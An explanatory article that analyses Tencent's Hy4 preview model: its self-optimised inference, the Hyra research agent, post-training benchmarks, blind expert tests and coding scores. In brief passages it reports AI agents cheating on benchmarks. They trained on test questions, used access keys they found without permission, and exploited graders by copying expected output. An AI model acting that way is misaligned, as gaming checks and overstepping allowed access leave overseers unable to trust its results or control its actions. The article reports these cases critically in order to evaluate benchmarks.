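Tencent reports that Hy4 preview found bottlenecks in its own inference system, the software that runs the trained model, and improved the system over several rounds. This raised end-to-end throughput, the number of tokens the system handles per second across all requests, by 31.8%. The same chips can therefore do the same work in about 76% of the time, which lowers the computing cost per token by about 24% if nothing else changes.

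Part of the gain came from operator fusion, which reduces the time a chip spends moving numbers to and from memory. Take the gate in Hy4 preview's attention, which squeezes one list of numbers into the range from 0 to 1 and multiplies a second list by the result. Two separate programs would make five transfers: the first reads a list and writes the squeezed version, and the second reads both lists and writes the product. A fused program reads the two original lists and writes the product, which takes three. The arithmetic is the same, but there is less waiting. (Tencent hasn't listed the operations that the model fused, so this is only an illustration.)

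The model also optimised communication between chips. Hy4 preview is too large for one chip, and Tencent's example settings divide it among eight. Each chip calculates part of each layer, and the chips then combine their results, usually once after attention and once after the feed-forward stage. With 78 layers, that makes 156 exchanges per pass. Engineers can speed these up by sending less data, merging exchanges or letting the chips calculate while data is in transit.

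A gain of this size is plausible, and Tencent says it held across different text lengths and numbers of simultaneous requests, so it is less likely to reflect one favorable test setting. But the announcement describes the starting point only as "the baseline". Hy4 preview's architecture was new to Tencent, and its gates and four residual streams add many small operations, so a first working version probably left many that could be fused. A 31.8% gain would be far more impressive if experienced engineers had already tuned the baseline.

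Tencent also makes a stronger claim in its English announcement than in its Chinese one. In English, it writes that the result "demonstrates the model's ability to autonomously optimize its own inference infrastructure", but in Chinese it writes only that the result gives a preliminary indication of this ability. Neither announcement specifies the chips, how many hours engineers spent or who checked the new code.

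### Hyra, the research agent

Tencent was already working on automated research before Hy4 preview came out, and launched Hyra-1.0, short for Hunyuan Research Agent, on 21 July 2026. *腾讯发布科学发现智能体Hyra-1.0* ("Tencent releases the scientific-discovery agent Hyra-1.0"; 凤凰网科技, 2026) describes Hyra as a lightweight harness that searches for better solutions to problems with a measurable score. It uses a producer-consumer pipeline, in which one set of processes creates work and another handles it, so neither has to wait for the other. New attempts build on the record of earlier ones.

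Several of Hyra's first results concerned AI itself. In the NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of prediction error, it cut the time to 76.4 seconds. It also set records for training another small model in the NanoChat Autoresearch task and for the combined speed of 235 chip programs in the SOL-ExecBench benchmark.

According to 凤凰网科技, Hyra improved the best known result on 29 of 55 open problems in mathematics and science. Using sunspot records for 1749–1932, it derived a formula that explained 77% of the variation in nearly a century of later data that it had not used. Its method for arranging operations on an IBM quantum computer was 44.4% more efficient than SABRE, a standard method. It also proposed a molecule that beat the cancer drug olaparib on a combined score for binding and suitability as a drug. The score is a reason to test the molecule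 in a laboratory, but it can't replace that test.

The strongest result came at the end of July. For a finite set of integers *A*, mathematicians compare the number of distinct sums of two members with the number of distinct differences. Differences usually outnumber sums because *a* + *b* equals *b* + *a*, while *a* − *b* and *b* − *a* are different unless *a* = *b*. The set {0, 1, 3}, for example, has six sums and seven differences. The problem is how far sums can outnumber differences in exceptional sets. Let σ(*A*) be the number of sums divided by the size of *A*, and δ(*A*) the same for differences. A theorem from 1969 implies that σ(*A*) is never more than δ(*A*)², but in the best examples known, σ(*A*) was only about δ(*A*)<sup>1.1</sup>.

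With help from Hyra and the Hy3 model, Tencent's researchers found a family of sets that settles the matter. *Settling the Optimal Exponent Relating Sumsets and Difference Sets* (2026) proves that, for every positive even number *K*, the exponent exceeds

$$\frac{2K}{K+3}$$

For *K* = 10 this is 1.54, for *K* = 100 it is 1.94, and as *K* grows it approaches 2, so the old upper limit was the best possible. According to Daily News' *Tencent's Hyra AI Agent Solves 50-Year-Old Additive Combinatorics Problem*, there is a public version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Unlike most of Tencent's claims, this one doesn't depend on trusting the company's measurements. But it is evidence about Hyra and Hy3, not Hy4 preview, which wasn't out yet.

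Hy4 preview's own result with Hyra concerns bodies of constant width, which measure the same across in every direction. A ball is one example, but others of the same width have less volume. The three-dimensional Blaschke–Lebesgue problem is to find the one with the least. The leading candidates are two rounded tetrahedra named after Ernst Meissner, each with a volume of 0.41986 for a width of 1. Nobody has proved that they are the smallest, so mathematicians try to raise the proven lower bound on the volume.

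*An Improved Lower Bound for the Three-Dimensional Blaschke–Lebesgue Problem* (Nishioka, 2026) raised this bound from 0.364916 to 0.380799 in June. In August, Tencent announced that Hy4 preview and Hyra had reached 0.41104, which narrowed the gap to the conjectured minimum from 9.3% to 2.1%. Tencent described this as leaving only the last 2% before a final proof, but the size of the gap doesn't show how hard it is to close, which may take a different idea. In October, *A 0.41275 lower bound for the three-dimensional Blaschke-Lebesgue problem* (2026) reduced the gap to 1.7%.

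Tencent paired the full Hy4 with the new Hyra 2.0. Together they found bottlenecks in the pre-training system and raised its throughput by 20.1%, the technology outlet 智东西 reported in *腾讯Hy4开眼了* ("Tencent's Hy4 opens its eyes", 2026). The test used a smaller model with Hy4's architecture. At that rate, a 60-day training run would take 50 days.

They also developed two scientific models that are separate from Hy4, and Tencent released both for others to use. HyCell turns measurements of individual cells into numerical descriptions that researchers can compare. It has only 16 million parameters, but 智东西 reports that it roughly matched Stack, a leading model about 14 times its size, on seven collections of cell data that it had not trained on. HyPDE predicts how physical systems such as fluids change over time. In tests on 13 sets of simulations, it had a lower error than Walrus, another leading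 model, on nine sets when predicting a single step, on ten over steps 1–20 and on eight over steps 21–60.

### PostTrainBench

*PostTrainBench* (2026) directly tests whether a model can help to train others. An agent receives a small language model that has only been pre-trained, a target benchmark and ten hours on one H100, a powerful Nvidia chip. The agent has to find or create data, choose a training method and run the training. Its score is the trained model's result on the target benchmark, averaged over several such tasks.

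Hy4 preview reportedly scored 35.6. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best agent scored 23.2, while the versions of the small models post-trained by their own developers scored 51.1. If Tencent used the same tasks and weights, Hy4 preview was well ahead of the best agent from five months earlier but some way behind the models' developers.

Newer rivals are harder to compare. *TrainExplorer* (2026) gives these results for one of the small models, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B:

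| Agent's model and harness | Average of seven tasks | Tool calling | Open-ended chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 36.5 | 93.5 | 13.6 |
| Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 30.8 | 47.0 | 37.2 |
| Kimi K3 in Claude Code | 30.3 | 0.0 | 28.5 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 27.5 | 46.0 | 8.0 |
| Grok 4.5 in Cursor | 19.9 | 0.0 | 7.8 |
| *Alibaba's own post-trained version* | 44.8 | 84.0 | 49.2 |
| *No post-training* | 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

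Hy4 preview's score of 35.6 would rank second in this table, but it is comparable only if it also comes from Qwen3-4B alone. The benchmark uses other small models too, and the choice of model affects the score. The developers' own versions of these models score 51.1 overall and 44.8 for Qwen3-4B. Each score is an average, and results vary widely between tasks. The agent running GPT-5.6 Sol trained a better tool-calling model than Alibaba's but a poor chat model, while the agent running Kimi K3 scored zero on tool calling.

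The harness also affects the score. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes several systems that improved results by giving the agent a more structured way to plan, prepare data or record what it had tried. In the original experiments, some agents cheated by training on the test questions, downloading models that others had already post-trained, or using access keys they found to generate data without permission. A high score is therefore convincing only if the testers checked for such cheating.

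Even a high score earned without cheating shows a limited skill. The agent spends ten hours applying largely familiar methods to a small model, whereas Tencent's researchers have to decide how to train a 770-billion-parameter model, and a single failed run at that size can be very expensive.

### Faster engineering or a self-improving loop

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) distinguishes between agents making training or inference more efficient and the research process itself becoming more efficient. Similarly, *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) calls improvement recursive when the means of improving also improve, so that gains can compound. In ordinary automated research, the agent improves the code but is itself unchanged at the end of the run.

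By this standard, Tencent's evidence shows faster engineering of a fixed system. The 31.8% gain made Hy4 preview cheaper to run, but its weights stayed the same, so it was no better at finding the next improvement. Feeding logs from one round into the next helps an agent avoid repeating mistakes, and many research agents do this. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) sets out seven milestones toward recursive self-improvement, starting with refinement within a single task and moving on to lasting changes in the system. Tencent has shown a good deal of refinement within tasks, but has only claimed some lasting changes.

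The gains could still contribute to a loop in which the model helps train its successor. Reinforcement learning spends much of its time generating attempts, so faster inference can also speed up training. If generation took 70% of the time, a 31.8% rise in its throughput would shorten the whole process by about 17%. The 20.1% gain in pre-training throughput would help more directly, because a company can use the time saved to train a larger model or run more experiments. But Tencent measured that gain on a smaller model and hasn't reported using either improvement to train a successor.

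To demonstrate a loop, Tencent would have to show that one model helped make the next one better or quicker to develop, and that the next model then helped more. The gaps between releases from Hy3 preview to the full Hy4 were 74, 53 and 68 days, so releases did not steadily speed up. This is weak evidence, because release dates also depend on business decisions and on how much each version changes. Tencent's own assessment in November is stronger evidence. According to 智东西, the company acknowledged that the full Hy4 was still far behind the best closed models on its hardest internal tests, including those for improving AI models.

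## Blind comparisons by human experts

Most early news reports about Hy4 preview reported that experts in a blind test rated its work slightly above that of two Chinese rivals. The experts did not know which model had produced each output. Tencent built Hy4 preview for professional work, so the opinion of professionals is relevant evidence. But the lead is small enough to be chance, and Tencent ran the test itself.

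Tencent uses such tests partly because it distrusts public benchmarks. In November its team said that older ones such as GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, no longer separate the best models, Yicai Global reported. The team said it relies on better training data and a range of internal evaluations instead of trying to top leaderboards. Experts can also judge things that automatic scoring handles badly, such as whether code will be easy to maintain or whether a fix does what the user wanted. But nobody outside the company can repeat an internal evaluation.

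### The engineering test

163 of Tencent's own experts rated the models' outputs on 203 engineering tasks. Hy4 preview averaged 2.99 out of 4, Kimi K3 2.94 and GLM-5.3 2.92. On the model card, Tencent also gives the percentage of tasks that Hy4 preview won, tied and lost against each rival. The task counts in brackets are calculated from those percentages.

| Hy4 preview against | Lead in average score | Wins | Ties | Losses |
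|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 0.07 | 46.8% (95) | 12.8% (26) | 40.4% (82) |
| Kimi K3 | 0.05 | 51.2% (104) | 7.9% (16) | 40.9% (83) |

Tencent wrote only that the model came out "slightly ahead". The News International's headline, *Tencent's Hy4 AI model beats rivals in coding tests* (2026), sounds more decisive, but the article describes the lead as narrow. Jing Daily's *Tencent touts new AI model it claims outperforms Z.AI, Moonshot* also mentions the slim margin and warns that outside benchmarks give a "messier" picture.

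The card gives no scores for Hy3 or the leading closed models, so the test compares Hy4 preview with only two competitors and doesn't show progress within Tencent's own series.

### Could the lead be chance?

The answer depends on how many separate verdicts there were. The card doesn't state how many experts rated each task, but Tencent very probably counted one verdict per task for each rival. All six percentages correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 203, and the three counts in each comparison add up to exactly 203. Only about one in five percentages with one decimal place would match in this way. Two percentages in each comparison determine the third, so four of the matches are independent, and the chance of getting all four by accident is about one in 600.

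That verdict could still combine several experts' ratings. If only one expert had scored each task in whole numbers from 1 to 4, ties would probably be more common than 8% or 13%, because even two unrelated scores would match at least a quarter of the time if both had the same distribution over the four values. Tencent may have used a finer scale or averaged several ratings, or the experts may have avoided ties because they saw the outputs side by side.

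With one verdict per task, a sign test can estimate the role of chance. It leaves out the ties and treats each remaining task like a coin toss, as if both models were equally likely to win. Against GLM-5.3 there were 95 + 82 = 177 such tasks. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 95 to 82, in either direction, is

$$p = 2\sum_{k=95}^{177}\binom{177}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{177} \approx 0.37$$

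If the two models were equally good, more than a third of such tests would still produce a gap at least this large. The same calculation for the 104 wins and 83 losses against Kimi K3 gives a probability of about 0.14. Researchers usually treat a difference as real only when this probability is below 0.05, and both values are well above that.

Leaving out ties, Hy4 preview won 53.7% of tasks against GLM-5.3 (95% confidence interval roughly 46% to 61%) and 55.6% against Kimi K3 (roughly 48% to 63%). These results are compatible with Hy4 preview being slightly worse than either rival, and also with it winning about six tasks in ten, so they don't show that the models are equal.

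If Hy4 preview's true win rates equal the ones Tencent observed, Tencent would have needed a larger test to have an 80% chance of detecting the model's lead, with about 670 tasks for the comparison with Kimi K3 and about 1,700 for the one with GLM-5.3.

Even these calculations may make the results look too certain, because a sign test assumes that the verdicts are independent. There were more tasks than experts, so some experts must have rated more than one task, and their tastes counted more than once. Tasks from the same software project could also favour the same model. Hy4 preview's average is 2.99 in both comparisons, so Tencent probably used the same outputs for both. A lucky run on these tasks would then have helped it against both rivals, so the two leads don't confirm each other as leads from separate tests might.

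### Why the averages and the wins disagree

GLM-5.3 had the lowest average score, but it did better against Hy4 preview than Kimi K3 did. Hy4 preview won 13 more tasks than it lost against GLM-5.3, and 21 more than it lost against Kimi K3.

This can happen because a win counts the same whether the margin is large or small, while an average depends on the margins. A model that wins two tasks by half a point each and loses a third by two points has won most of the tasks but has the lower average.

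Over 203 tasks, Hy4 preview's average lead of 0.07 over GLM-5.3 adds up to about 14 points, and its lead of 0.05 over Kimi K3 adds up to about 10, even though it won more often against Kimi K3. If its wins averaged one point each, its losses must have averaged about 0.99 points against GLM-5.3 and 1.13 against Kimi K3. Hy4 preview may have usually done a little better than Kimi K3 but sometimes failed badly where Kimi K3 succeeded. Or most of the margins against Kimi K3 may have been small in both directions. The card doesn't include the individual scores, which would show which explanation is right.

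The disagreement may also mean very little, because Kimi K3's average is only 0.02 higher than GLM-5.3's, or about four points in total over all 203 tasks. Different scores on a few tasks could have reversed their order.

Like the win counts, the average scores don't rule out chance. Their uncertainty depends on how much scores varied from task to task, which the card doesn't report. If the models' scores differed by one point on every task that wasn't a tie, the 95% intervals for Hy4 preview's lead would both include zero, running from about −0.06 to 0.20 against GLM-5.3 and from −0.08 to 0.18 against Kimi K3.

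### What blinding can and can't prevent

Blinding matters a great deal when a company's own staff judge its product. Tencent's engineers may want their employer's model to do well or may be weary of it, and either feeling could affect their scores if they saw the models' names. Hiding the names removes most of that influence. The side-by-side format also helps, because if the same expert scores every model's output for a task, a strict expert lowers all the scores together and the comparison stays fair.

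Even in a blind comparison, experts can sometimes recognise a model from patterns in its output. Hy4 preview tends to check its own work too much, and people who had used it or Hy3 at work might notice a familiar layout or way of explaining changes. Testers can check how well the blinding worked by asking the raters to guess which model produced each answer. The card doesn't state whether Tencent did this.

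Blinding also doesn't affect which tasks are chosen. If the 203 tasks resembled the work that Tencent's specialists had turned into training data, Hy4 preview could have an advantage over its rivals, because its training would have covered the programming languages, tools and conventions that Tencent's teams prefer. This could happen even if none of the test tasks appeared in its training data.

The raters may share those preferences. If the engineers who helped build the training data like short functions and detailed comments, the model could learn to write that way, and their colleagues could then give it higher marks without knowing whose code they are reading. This would benefit Tencent, since the model would suit its staff, but a company with different habits might not benefit as much. The card doesn't state whether any of the 163 raters had also worked on the training data.

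Developers usually train several versions of a model and keep the one that does best on their internal evaluations. If Tencent chose the final version of Hy4 partly by its results on these tasks, the reported score would be somewhat too high, because some of that version's lead would be due to luck on those tasks. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 would not have had this advantage. Testing only the final version on a new set of tasks would avoid the problem.

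The software used to run the models could also have favoured one of them. If all three worked inside Tencent's CodeBuddy during the test, Hy4 preview had its own developer's tools and prompts, while its rivals had ones that their developers hadn't designed them for. Neither the card nor Tencent's launch announcement specifies which software was used.

### Why the rating rules matter

The card doesn't include the tasks or the instructions to the raters, so a score of 2.99 is hard to interpret. It could describe work that is ready to use after small corrections, or work that looks good but needs another hour from an engineer. The experts may have run the code or only read it.

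A trial by a Chinese technology outlet shows how much this can change a score. In 极客公园's *腾讯重金投入 AI 之后，混元 Hy4 preview 交出了什么* (2026; roughly, "After Tencent's heavy investment in AI, what has Hy4 preview delivered?"), journalists describe asking the model for a 3D drone-racing game. It spent 1 hour and 39 minutes writing one with three computer-controlled opponents and 164 collision zones. But when they opened the file, they saw a blank white page, because the game needed a local server that had shut down when the task ended. After they reported the problem, the model took another 20 minutes to produce a version that opened with a double click.

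An expert who only read the code might have scored the first version highly, while one who double-clicked the file might have given it the lowest score. A rule allowing one round of feedback would have produced a third result.

In another of the outlet's trials, Hy4 preview checked six expense claims against a set of 12 documents. It calculated the approved total correctly but applied the wrong version of the company's rules to one claim. The mistake didn't change the amount, because the relevant limit was the same in both versions. A rater would have had to check the reasoning as well as the total to notice it, and would then probably have taken off marks. Expert rating is most useful when raters catch errors like this, which they can do only if they have the time and instructions to look for them.

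Raters who see only the finished work also can't mark Hy4 preview down for reasoning too long. An engineer waiting for the answer might prefer a slightly worse one that arrives much sooner.

### The earlier test of Hy3

Tencent had already run this kind of test on Hy3 in July, when 270 experts rated outputs on tasks from their own work. Hy3 averaged 2.67 out of 4, against 2.51 for GLM-5.1. Tencent reported that Hy3's lead was largest in front-end development (the part of a website or app that users see), data and storage, and the automated building and release of software. It gives no such breakdown for Hy4 preview, so an engineer can't tell whether the model, which has a small lead overall, is far ahead in some kinds of work and behind in others.

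The rise from 2.67 for Hy3 to 2.99 for Hy4 preview is not a reliable measure of Tencent's improvement. The August test used a different group of experts, and its tasks may have been easier or its rating rules more generous. The GLM scores rose even more, from 2.51 for GLM-5.1 to 2.92 for GLM-5.3, but for the same reasons this doesn't establish that Z.ai improved faster than Tencent and cut its deficit from 0.16 to 0.07. Tencent could have measured its own progress directly by including Hy3 in the August test.

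### The finance test of the full Hy4

For the full Hy4, the model's developers ran a larger test in finance with Tencent Financial Technology, the company's financial-services arm. The test covered 579 tasks and had 213 finance professionals as raters, 153 of them from other institutions. About 70% had more than five years' experience, though it is unclear from Tencent's announcement whether this refers to all the raters or only to those from outside.

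| Model | Average score | Full Hy4's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Full Hy4 | 3.04 | – |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2.97 | 0.07 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.68 | 0.36 |
| GLM-5.3 | 2.68 | 0.36 |

The most important improvement is that nearly three-quarters of the professionals who did the rating didn't work for Tencent, so they were less likely to share its house style or recognise its models. They had probably also seen how several firms work, which makes their judgement more useful to other users. Tencent could have strengthened this evidence by publishing separate averages for the outside and internal raters. If the two groups had agreed, loyalty and shared habits would be unlikely explanations for the lead.

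The larger number of tasks also reduces the role of chance. A sign test isn't possible because the announcement gives only average scores, not wins, ties and losses. If every model attempted all 579 tasks and the maximum score was again 4, the leads over Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 are unlikely to be due to chance. Even if two models' scores differed by the full four points on every task, in one direction or the other, a gap of 0.36 would be about 2.2 standard errors, just above the usual threshold for statistical significance.

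The lead over DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is much less certain. It would pass the usual threshold for statistical significance only if the differences between the two models' scores had a standard deviation below about 0.86 points. This is possible, but differences of one point on most tasks would already give a larger standard deviation. "Flash" usually refers to a company's smaller, cheaper models, so a near-tie would matter to anyone choosing by price. The announcement gives no score for a larger DeepSeek model.

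The choice of tasks could favour Hy4 even with outside raters. Tencent describes the test tasks as real-world financial work but hasn't said in the announcement who chose them or how closely they resembled the financial tasks in the full Hy4's training. A model trained on a certain kind of report may write that kind better than its rivals do, and independent raters would then be right to prefer it, but its lead would be weak evidence of how well it does other financial work.

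Tencent's published scores for the finance test cover the full Hy4 but not Hy4 preview, so they can't show how good the preview is. GLM-5.3 trailed Hy4 preview by 0.07 in the engineering test and the full Hy4 by 0.36 in the finance test. The difference between those gaps doesn't measure how much Hy4 improved, because GLM-5.3 may be weaker in finance than in engineering.

The preview would probably have scored lower than the full Hy4, which beat it by 12.03 percentage points on a separate investment-research benchmark from the financial AI company Rabyte. That gap can't be converted into points on the professionals' scale, but the full Hy4 led DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash by only 0.07 points there, so even a small drop could have put the preview in second place.

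## Benchmark scores reported by Tencent

Tencent also published Hy4 preview's scores on public benchmarks, which cover more kinds of work than the company's blind test. The model did well on coding tasks of moderate length, much worse on the longest ones, and poorly on research-level physics.

| Use | Benchmark | What the model has to do | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Complete technical tasks by typing commands in a terminal | 85.4 |
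| Coding | SWE-bench Multilingual | Fix problems in real software projects in nine programming languages | 82.9 |
| Coding | SWE-bench Pro | Make larger changes to real projects, often across several files | 65.7 |
| Coding | DeepSWE | Complete software-engineering tasks set by the company Datacurve | 64.3 |
| Coding | SWE-Marathon | Complete very long software projects | 31.9 |
| Research | GPQA Diamond | Answer hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry | 92.3 |
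| Research | Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | Answer specialist questions from many fields | 43.4 |
| Research | Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | The same, with aids such as web search | 55.4 |
| Research | CritPt | Solve unpublished research problems in physics | 16.9 |

Tencent presents its results as an image on the model card. Of the scores above, only the GPQA Diamond score also appears there as text, so copies of the others may contain transcription errors. Users have since added several scores to Tencent's Hugging Face page as "community evaluation results". That label means that users added the scores, not necessarily that they ran the tests.

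### What the scores measure

A program checks the results of the coding tests. Terminal-Bench, for example, gives the model a small isolated computer and a goal, such as repairing a broken server, then tests the state of the computer when the model finishes. Version 2.0 had 89 tasks. If version 2.1 has the same number, Hy4 preview's score of 85.4% means it completed 76.

GPQA Diamond has 198 questions with four options each, so guessing would score about 25%. Hy4 preview missed about 15. A rival model that scored 94% would have answered only about three more correctly.

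Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions, most of which require a short answer. Another language model usually marks each answer by comparing it with the correct one. About one question in seven includes an image. Hy4 preview can't read images, so Tencent presumably left those questions out, and the model's score isn't strictly comparable with scores on the whole exam.

CritPt is much closer to research. Physicists wrote its 71 problems to resemble ones they might give a junior colleague, and the model must work out a final answer that is very hard to guess. A score of 16.9% corresponds to about 12 problems solved. This score is more informative to a scientist than the 92.3% on GPQA Diamond, because choosing the right option out of four is far easier than completing a long derivation without a mistake.

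Tencent's selection also includes four tests of office and financial work, which differ in what they measure:

- **OfficeQA Pro** requires the model to find and combine figures in about 89,000 pages of old US Treasury bulletins. Each question has one correct answer.
- **APEX-Agents** has tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law. The model works with a project's files, and specialists have written a list of criteria that its result must meet.
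- **GDPval-AA** uses tasks from 44 occupations. A language model compares two anonymous results at a time and picks the better one.
- **JobBench** is a further test of tasks from people's jobs.

GDPval-AA turns its comparisons into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. If one model's rating is *d* points higher than another's, its expected share of wins is

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

A lead of 100 points therefore means winning about 64% of comparisons. Unlike a percentage of solved tasks, the rating doesn't show whether either result was good enough to use.

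### One coding task from issue to hidden tests

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng and Da, 2025) contains 1,865 problems from 41 actively maintained software projects, including business applications and developer tools. A single problem might take a professional engineer hours or days. The following example is invented but follows the benchmark's procedure.

A project-management program emails its users every morning with the tasks due that day. Someone reports that users in Tokyo get the previous day's list. The benchmark's builders take the program's code from just before its developers fixed this fault and put it on an isolated computer. The agent receives the report, a list of requirements, and the names of any new functions the tests will use.

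The agent finds the code that sends the emails. It sees that the program gets today's date from the server's clock in London, where it is still the previous evening when it is morning in Tokyo. It writes a short script that reproduces the bug, changes the function to account for the user's time zone, and looks for other parts of the program that use the same function. It then submits its changes.

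The harness then runs tests that the agent has never seen. Some failed on the original code, such as one that checks the list for a user in Tokyo at 8 a.m. Others already passed, such as the same check for a user in London. The agent gets credit only if every test now passes. If it repairs the daily email but breaks a weekly summary that depends on the same function, it scores zero.

This makes the scoring objective but narrow. It doesn't measure how easy the new code will be to maintain, and a sound patch can fail because a test depends on a detail the instructions didn't specify.

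Developers usually report SWE-bench Pro results for the benchmark's 731 public problems. A score of 65.7% on those would mean 480 solved problems, with a 95% margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points. In Deng and Da's tests, widely used coding models scored below 45%. Hy4 preview's score is much higher, although some of the difference may come from the harness.

### The gain over Hy3 and the problem of long tasks

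On DeepSWE, Hy3 scored 28.0 and Hy4 preview, released less than two months later, scored 64.3. The share of failed tasks fell by half, from 72.0% to 35.7%.

Such a jump doesn't require the model to be twice as good at everything. Suppose a task has *n* steps, the model gets each one right with probability *q*, and a single mistake ruins the result. The chance of success is then

$$P = q^n$$

With 50 steps, raising *q* from 97.5% to 99.1% raises *P* from 28% to 64%. These are not measured error rates, since real agents can notice and correct mistakes, but the calculation shows how a moderate gain in reliability can greatly raise agent test scores. This may partly explain why the commentator 翔哥 found larger gains in engineering than in hard mathematics.

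The same effect lowers the model's chance of success as tasks get longer. At a 99.1% success rate per step, that chance falls to about 32% after 130 steps, roughly Hy4 preview's score on SWE-Marathon.

That benchmark, from the company Abundant, has only 20 tasks, but an attempt uses 27.2 million tokens on average, and the longest used 877 million, according to *SWE-Marathon* (2026). Most of these are probably tokens that the model rereads, because the harness normally sends the history of the task so far with each call. For example, an agent that makes 200 calls with an average history of 136,000 tokens would use 27.2 million in total without coming close to filling Hy4 preview's context window.

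When the benchmark came out in June 2026, the best agents solved fewer than 30% of its tasks. Hy4 preview's 31.9% would have beaten them, but by August GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 had reached about 42%. The score is the most awkward result in Tencent's table because the company had presented long development jobs as one of the preview's strengths.

The ten-point gap equals two tasks out of 20. If each attempt either passes or fails, a score of 31.9% requires at least eight attempts per task, since 51 successes in 160 attempts is the smallest combination that gives this figure. Repeating the tasks evens out lucky and unlucky attempts, but it doesn't broaden the selection of tasks. Two projects that happened to suit both rivals could account for the whole gap. Still, Hy4 preview also solved only 15 of 77 tasks on a long-horizon version of Terminal-Bench, which suggests a weakness on long work, according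 to a result that a user proposed adding to the model's Hugging Face page.

### Was it at the "open-source frontier"?

Tencent writes on the model card that its progress was "enough to put Hy4 preview at the open-source frontier". In its Chinese announcement, Tencent places the model firmly in the first tier of open-source models. The Chinese wording is easier to defend because a tier can include several models, while many readers will take "frontier" to mean that no open model is better.

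The claim does not hold in that stricter sense on Tencent's own figures. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 completed about a third more of the work on SWE-Marathon, and Hy4 preview's narrow lead over them in the blind test may be due to chance. It is reasonable to claim that the preview belongs to the leading group, since experts rated it close to both rivals and it scored high on the shorter coding tests.

The leading closed models were ahead of that group and still are in late 2026. 智东西 reported that by November even the full Hy4 trailed GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 in Tencent's published results, although it beat DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on several public tests of coding, search and office work. Tencent acknowledged a large gap in areas including advanced mathematics, long software projects and questions about images. The preview had less training than the full version, so it is presumably further behind.

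Tencent has some evidence that Hy4 is in a stronger position in science. The full Hy4 came first among open-source models on TenureTrail, Tencent's internal test of 123 research tasks in seven disciplines. But Tencent chose the tasks, and the result is for the full model, not the earlier preview.

### How the harness changes a score

Hy4 preview scored 43.4 on Humanity's Last Exam without tools and 55.4 with them, using the same weights both times. That 12-point gain is larger than the gap between Hy4 preview and its rivals on SWE-Marathon.

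In coding tests, every agent has tools, but harnesses differ in less obvious ways. One may show the model a whole file while another shows 100 lines at a time. When a task's history gets too long, one may summarise it and another may delete the oldest part, including the original instructions. A model trained to edit files one way may make more errors when a harness requires another. Deng and Da ran all their models in the same harness for this reason, though even a shared harness can suit one model better than another.

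Time limits matter especially for Hy4 preview because it tends to reason for too long. For example, a model that writes 50 tokens per second can write 180,000 tokens in an hour, which is enough for 200 steps of 900 tokens each. If it needs 1,800 tokens per step, it gets only 100 steps, even before counting the time its tools take. This weakness would cause more failed tasks under a strict limit and could go unnoticed under a generous one. Tencent doesn't name the harness or the time limits in the text of the model card.

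The number of attempts can make an even bigger difference. A model that solves 65.7% of tasks on the first try would solve

$$1 - (1 - 0.657)^3 \approx 96\%$$

within three tries, if each try were independent of the others. In practice the increase would be much smaller, because a model tends to fail the same hard tasks every time. But a score for the best of several attempts is never comparable with a score for a single one.

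Some agents also pass tests without doing the work. In 13.8% of attempts on SWE-Marathon, the agent tried to exploit the environment or the program that checks the result. For example, an agent might look for the expected output and copy it into its code. The benchmark's creators reviewed the tests for such loopholes and added several layers of checks.

### Contamination

A score can also be too high because the model saw the answers in training. This is called contamination, and it often happens by accident. The projects behind SWE-bench Pro's public problems are on the open internet along with the developers' solutions, so a company that collects large amounts of code may collect those solutions too.

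The effect depends on how many solutions the model remembers. Let *c* be the share of problems that it solves from memory and *p* its success rate on the rest. The reported score is then

$$S = c + (1-c)\,p$$

If Hy4 preview had memorized the solutions to 10% of the problems on SWE-bench Pro, its reported score of 65.7% would correspond to a success rate of 61.9% on the rest. Contamination on that scale wouldn't change the overall results much, but it could easily reverse the order of two models with similar scores.

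To check for this, Deng and Da divided the 41 projects into 11 whose problems are public, 12 whose problems they withhold, and 18 that belong to start-ups and have never been public. A model that does much better on the public problems than on the start-ups' private code has probably seen some of the solutions, unless the private problems are harder. Tencent's card gives only one score, so readers can't make this comparison.

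A developer can let test questions into its training data without noticing, even if it doesn't aim for high leaderboard rankings. As in the blind test, training on tasks that resemble the benchmark's could also raise the score more than it improves the model's general ability. This would be most worth checking on DeepSWE, where Hy4 preview gained so much. A similar gain on a new set of coding tasks would make this explanation unlikely.

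The questions in Humanity's Last Exam are public, so a model with web search may also come across a page that discusses the answer. Testers can block such pages, but only the ones they know about.

### What improved in the full Hy4

In November, Tencent compared the preview with the full Hy4 on several measures of its own and one from outside.

| Measure | Hy4 preview | Full Hy4 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
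| Hallucination rate | 12.95% | 7.2% | 44% lower |
| Errors from unsupported assumptions | 23.1% | 5.6% | 76% lower |
| GameDev | – | – | 19.1% higher |
| GameLogic | – | – | 9.8% higher |
| Investment Research Agent Benchmark | – | – | 12.03 percentage points higher |

The error rates matter most for office work, where a false statement in a long report can be hard to spot. A hallucination is a false or baseless statement that the model presents as fact. An unsupported assumption might be that a company's financial year ends in December, when nothing in the files indicates this. The preview's rate of unsupported assumptions was almost twice its hallucination rate, even though one would expect such assumptions to be a type of hallucination. Tencent must therefore have used different tests, different ways of counting, or a narrow definition of hallucination, but it doesn't explain which in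 the announcement.

Tencent links both improvements to training the model to get better at searching for recent information, combining several sources and checking whether they agree. The reduction in errors may therefore be smaller for someone who runs the full Hy4 without internet access. A model can also lower its hallucination rate by declining more questions. To rule that out, Tencent would have to report how many questions each version answered correctly.

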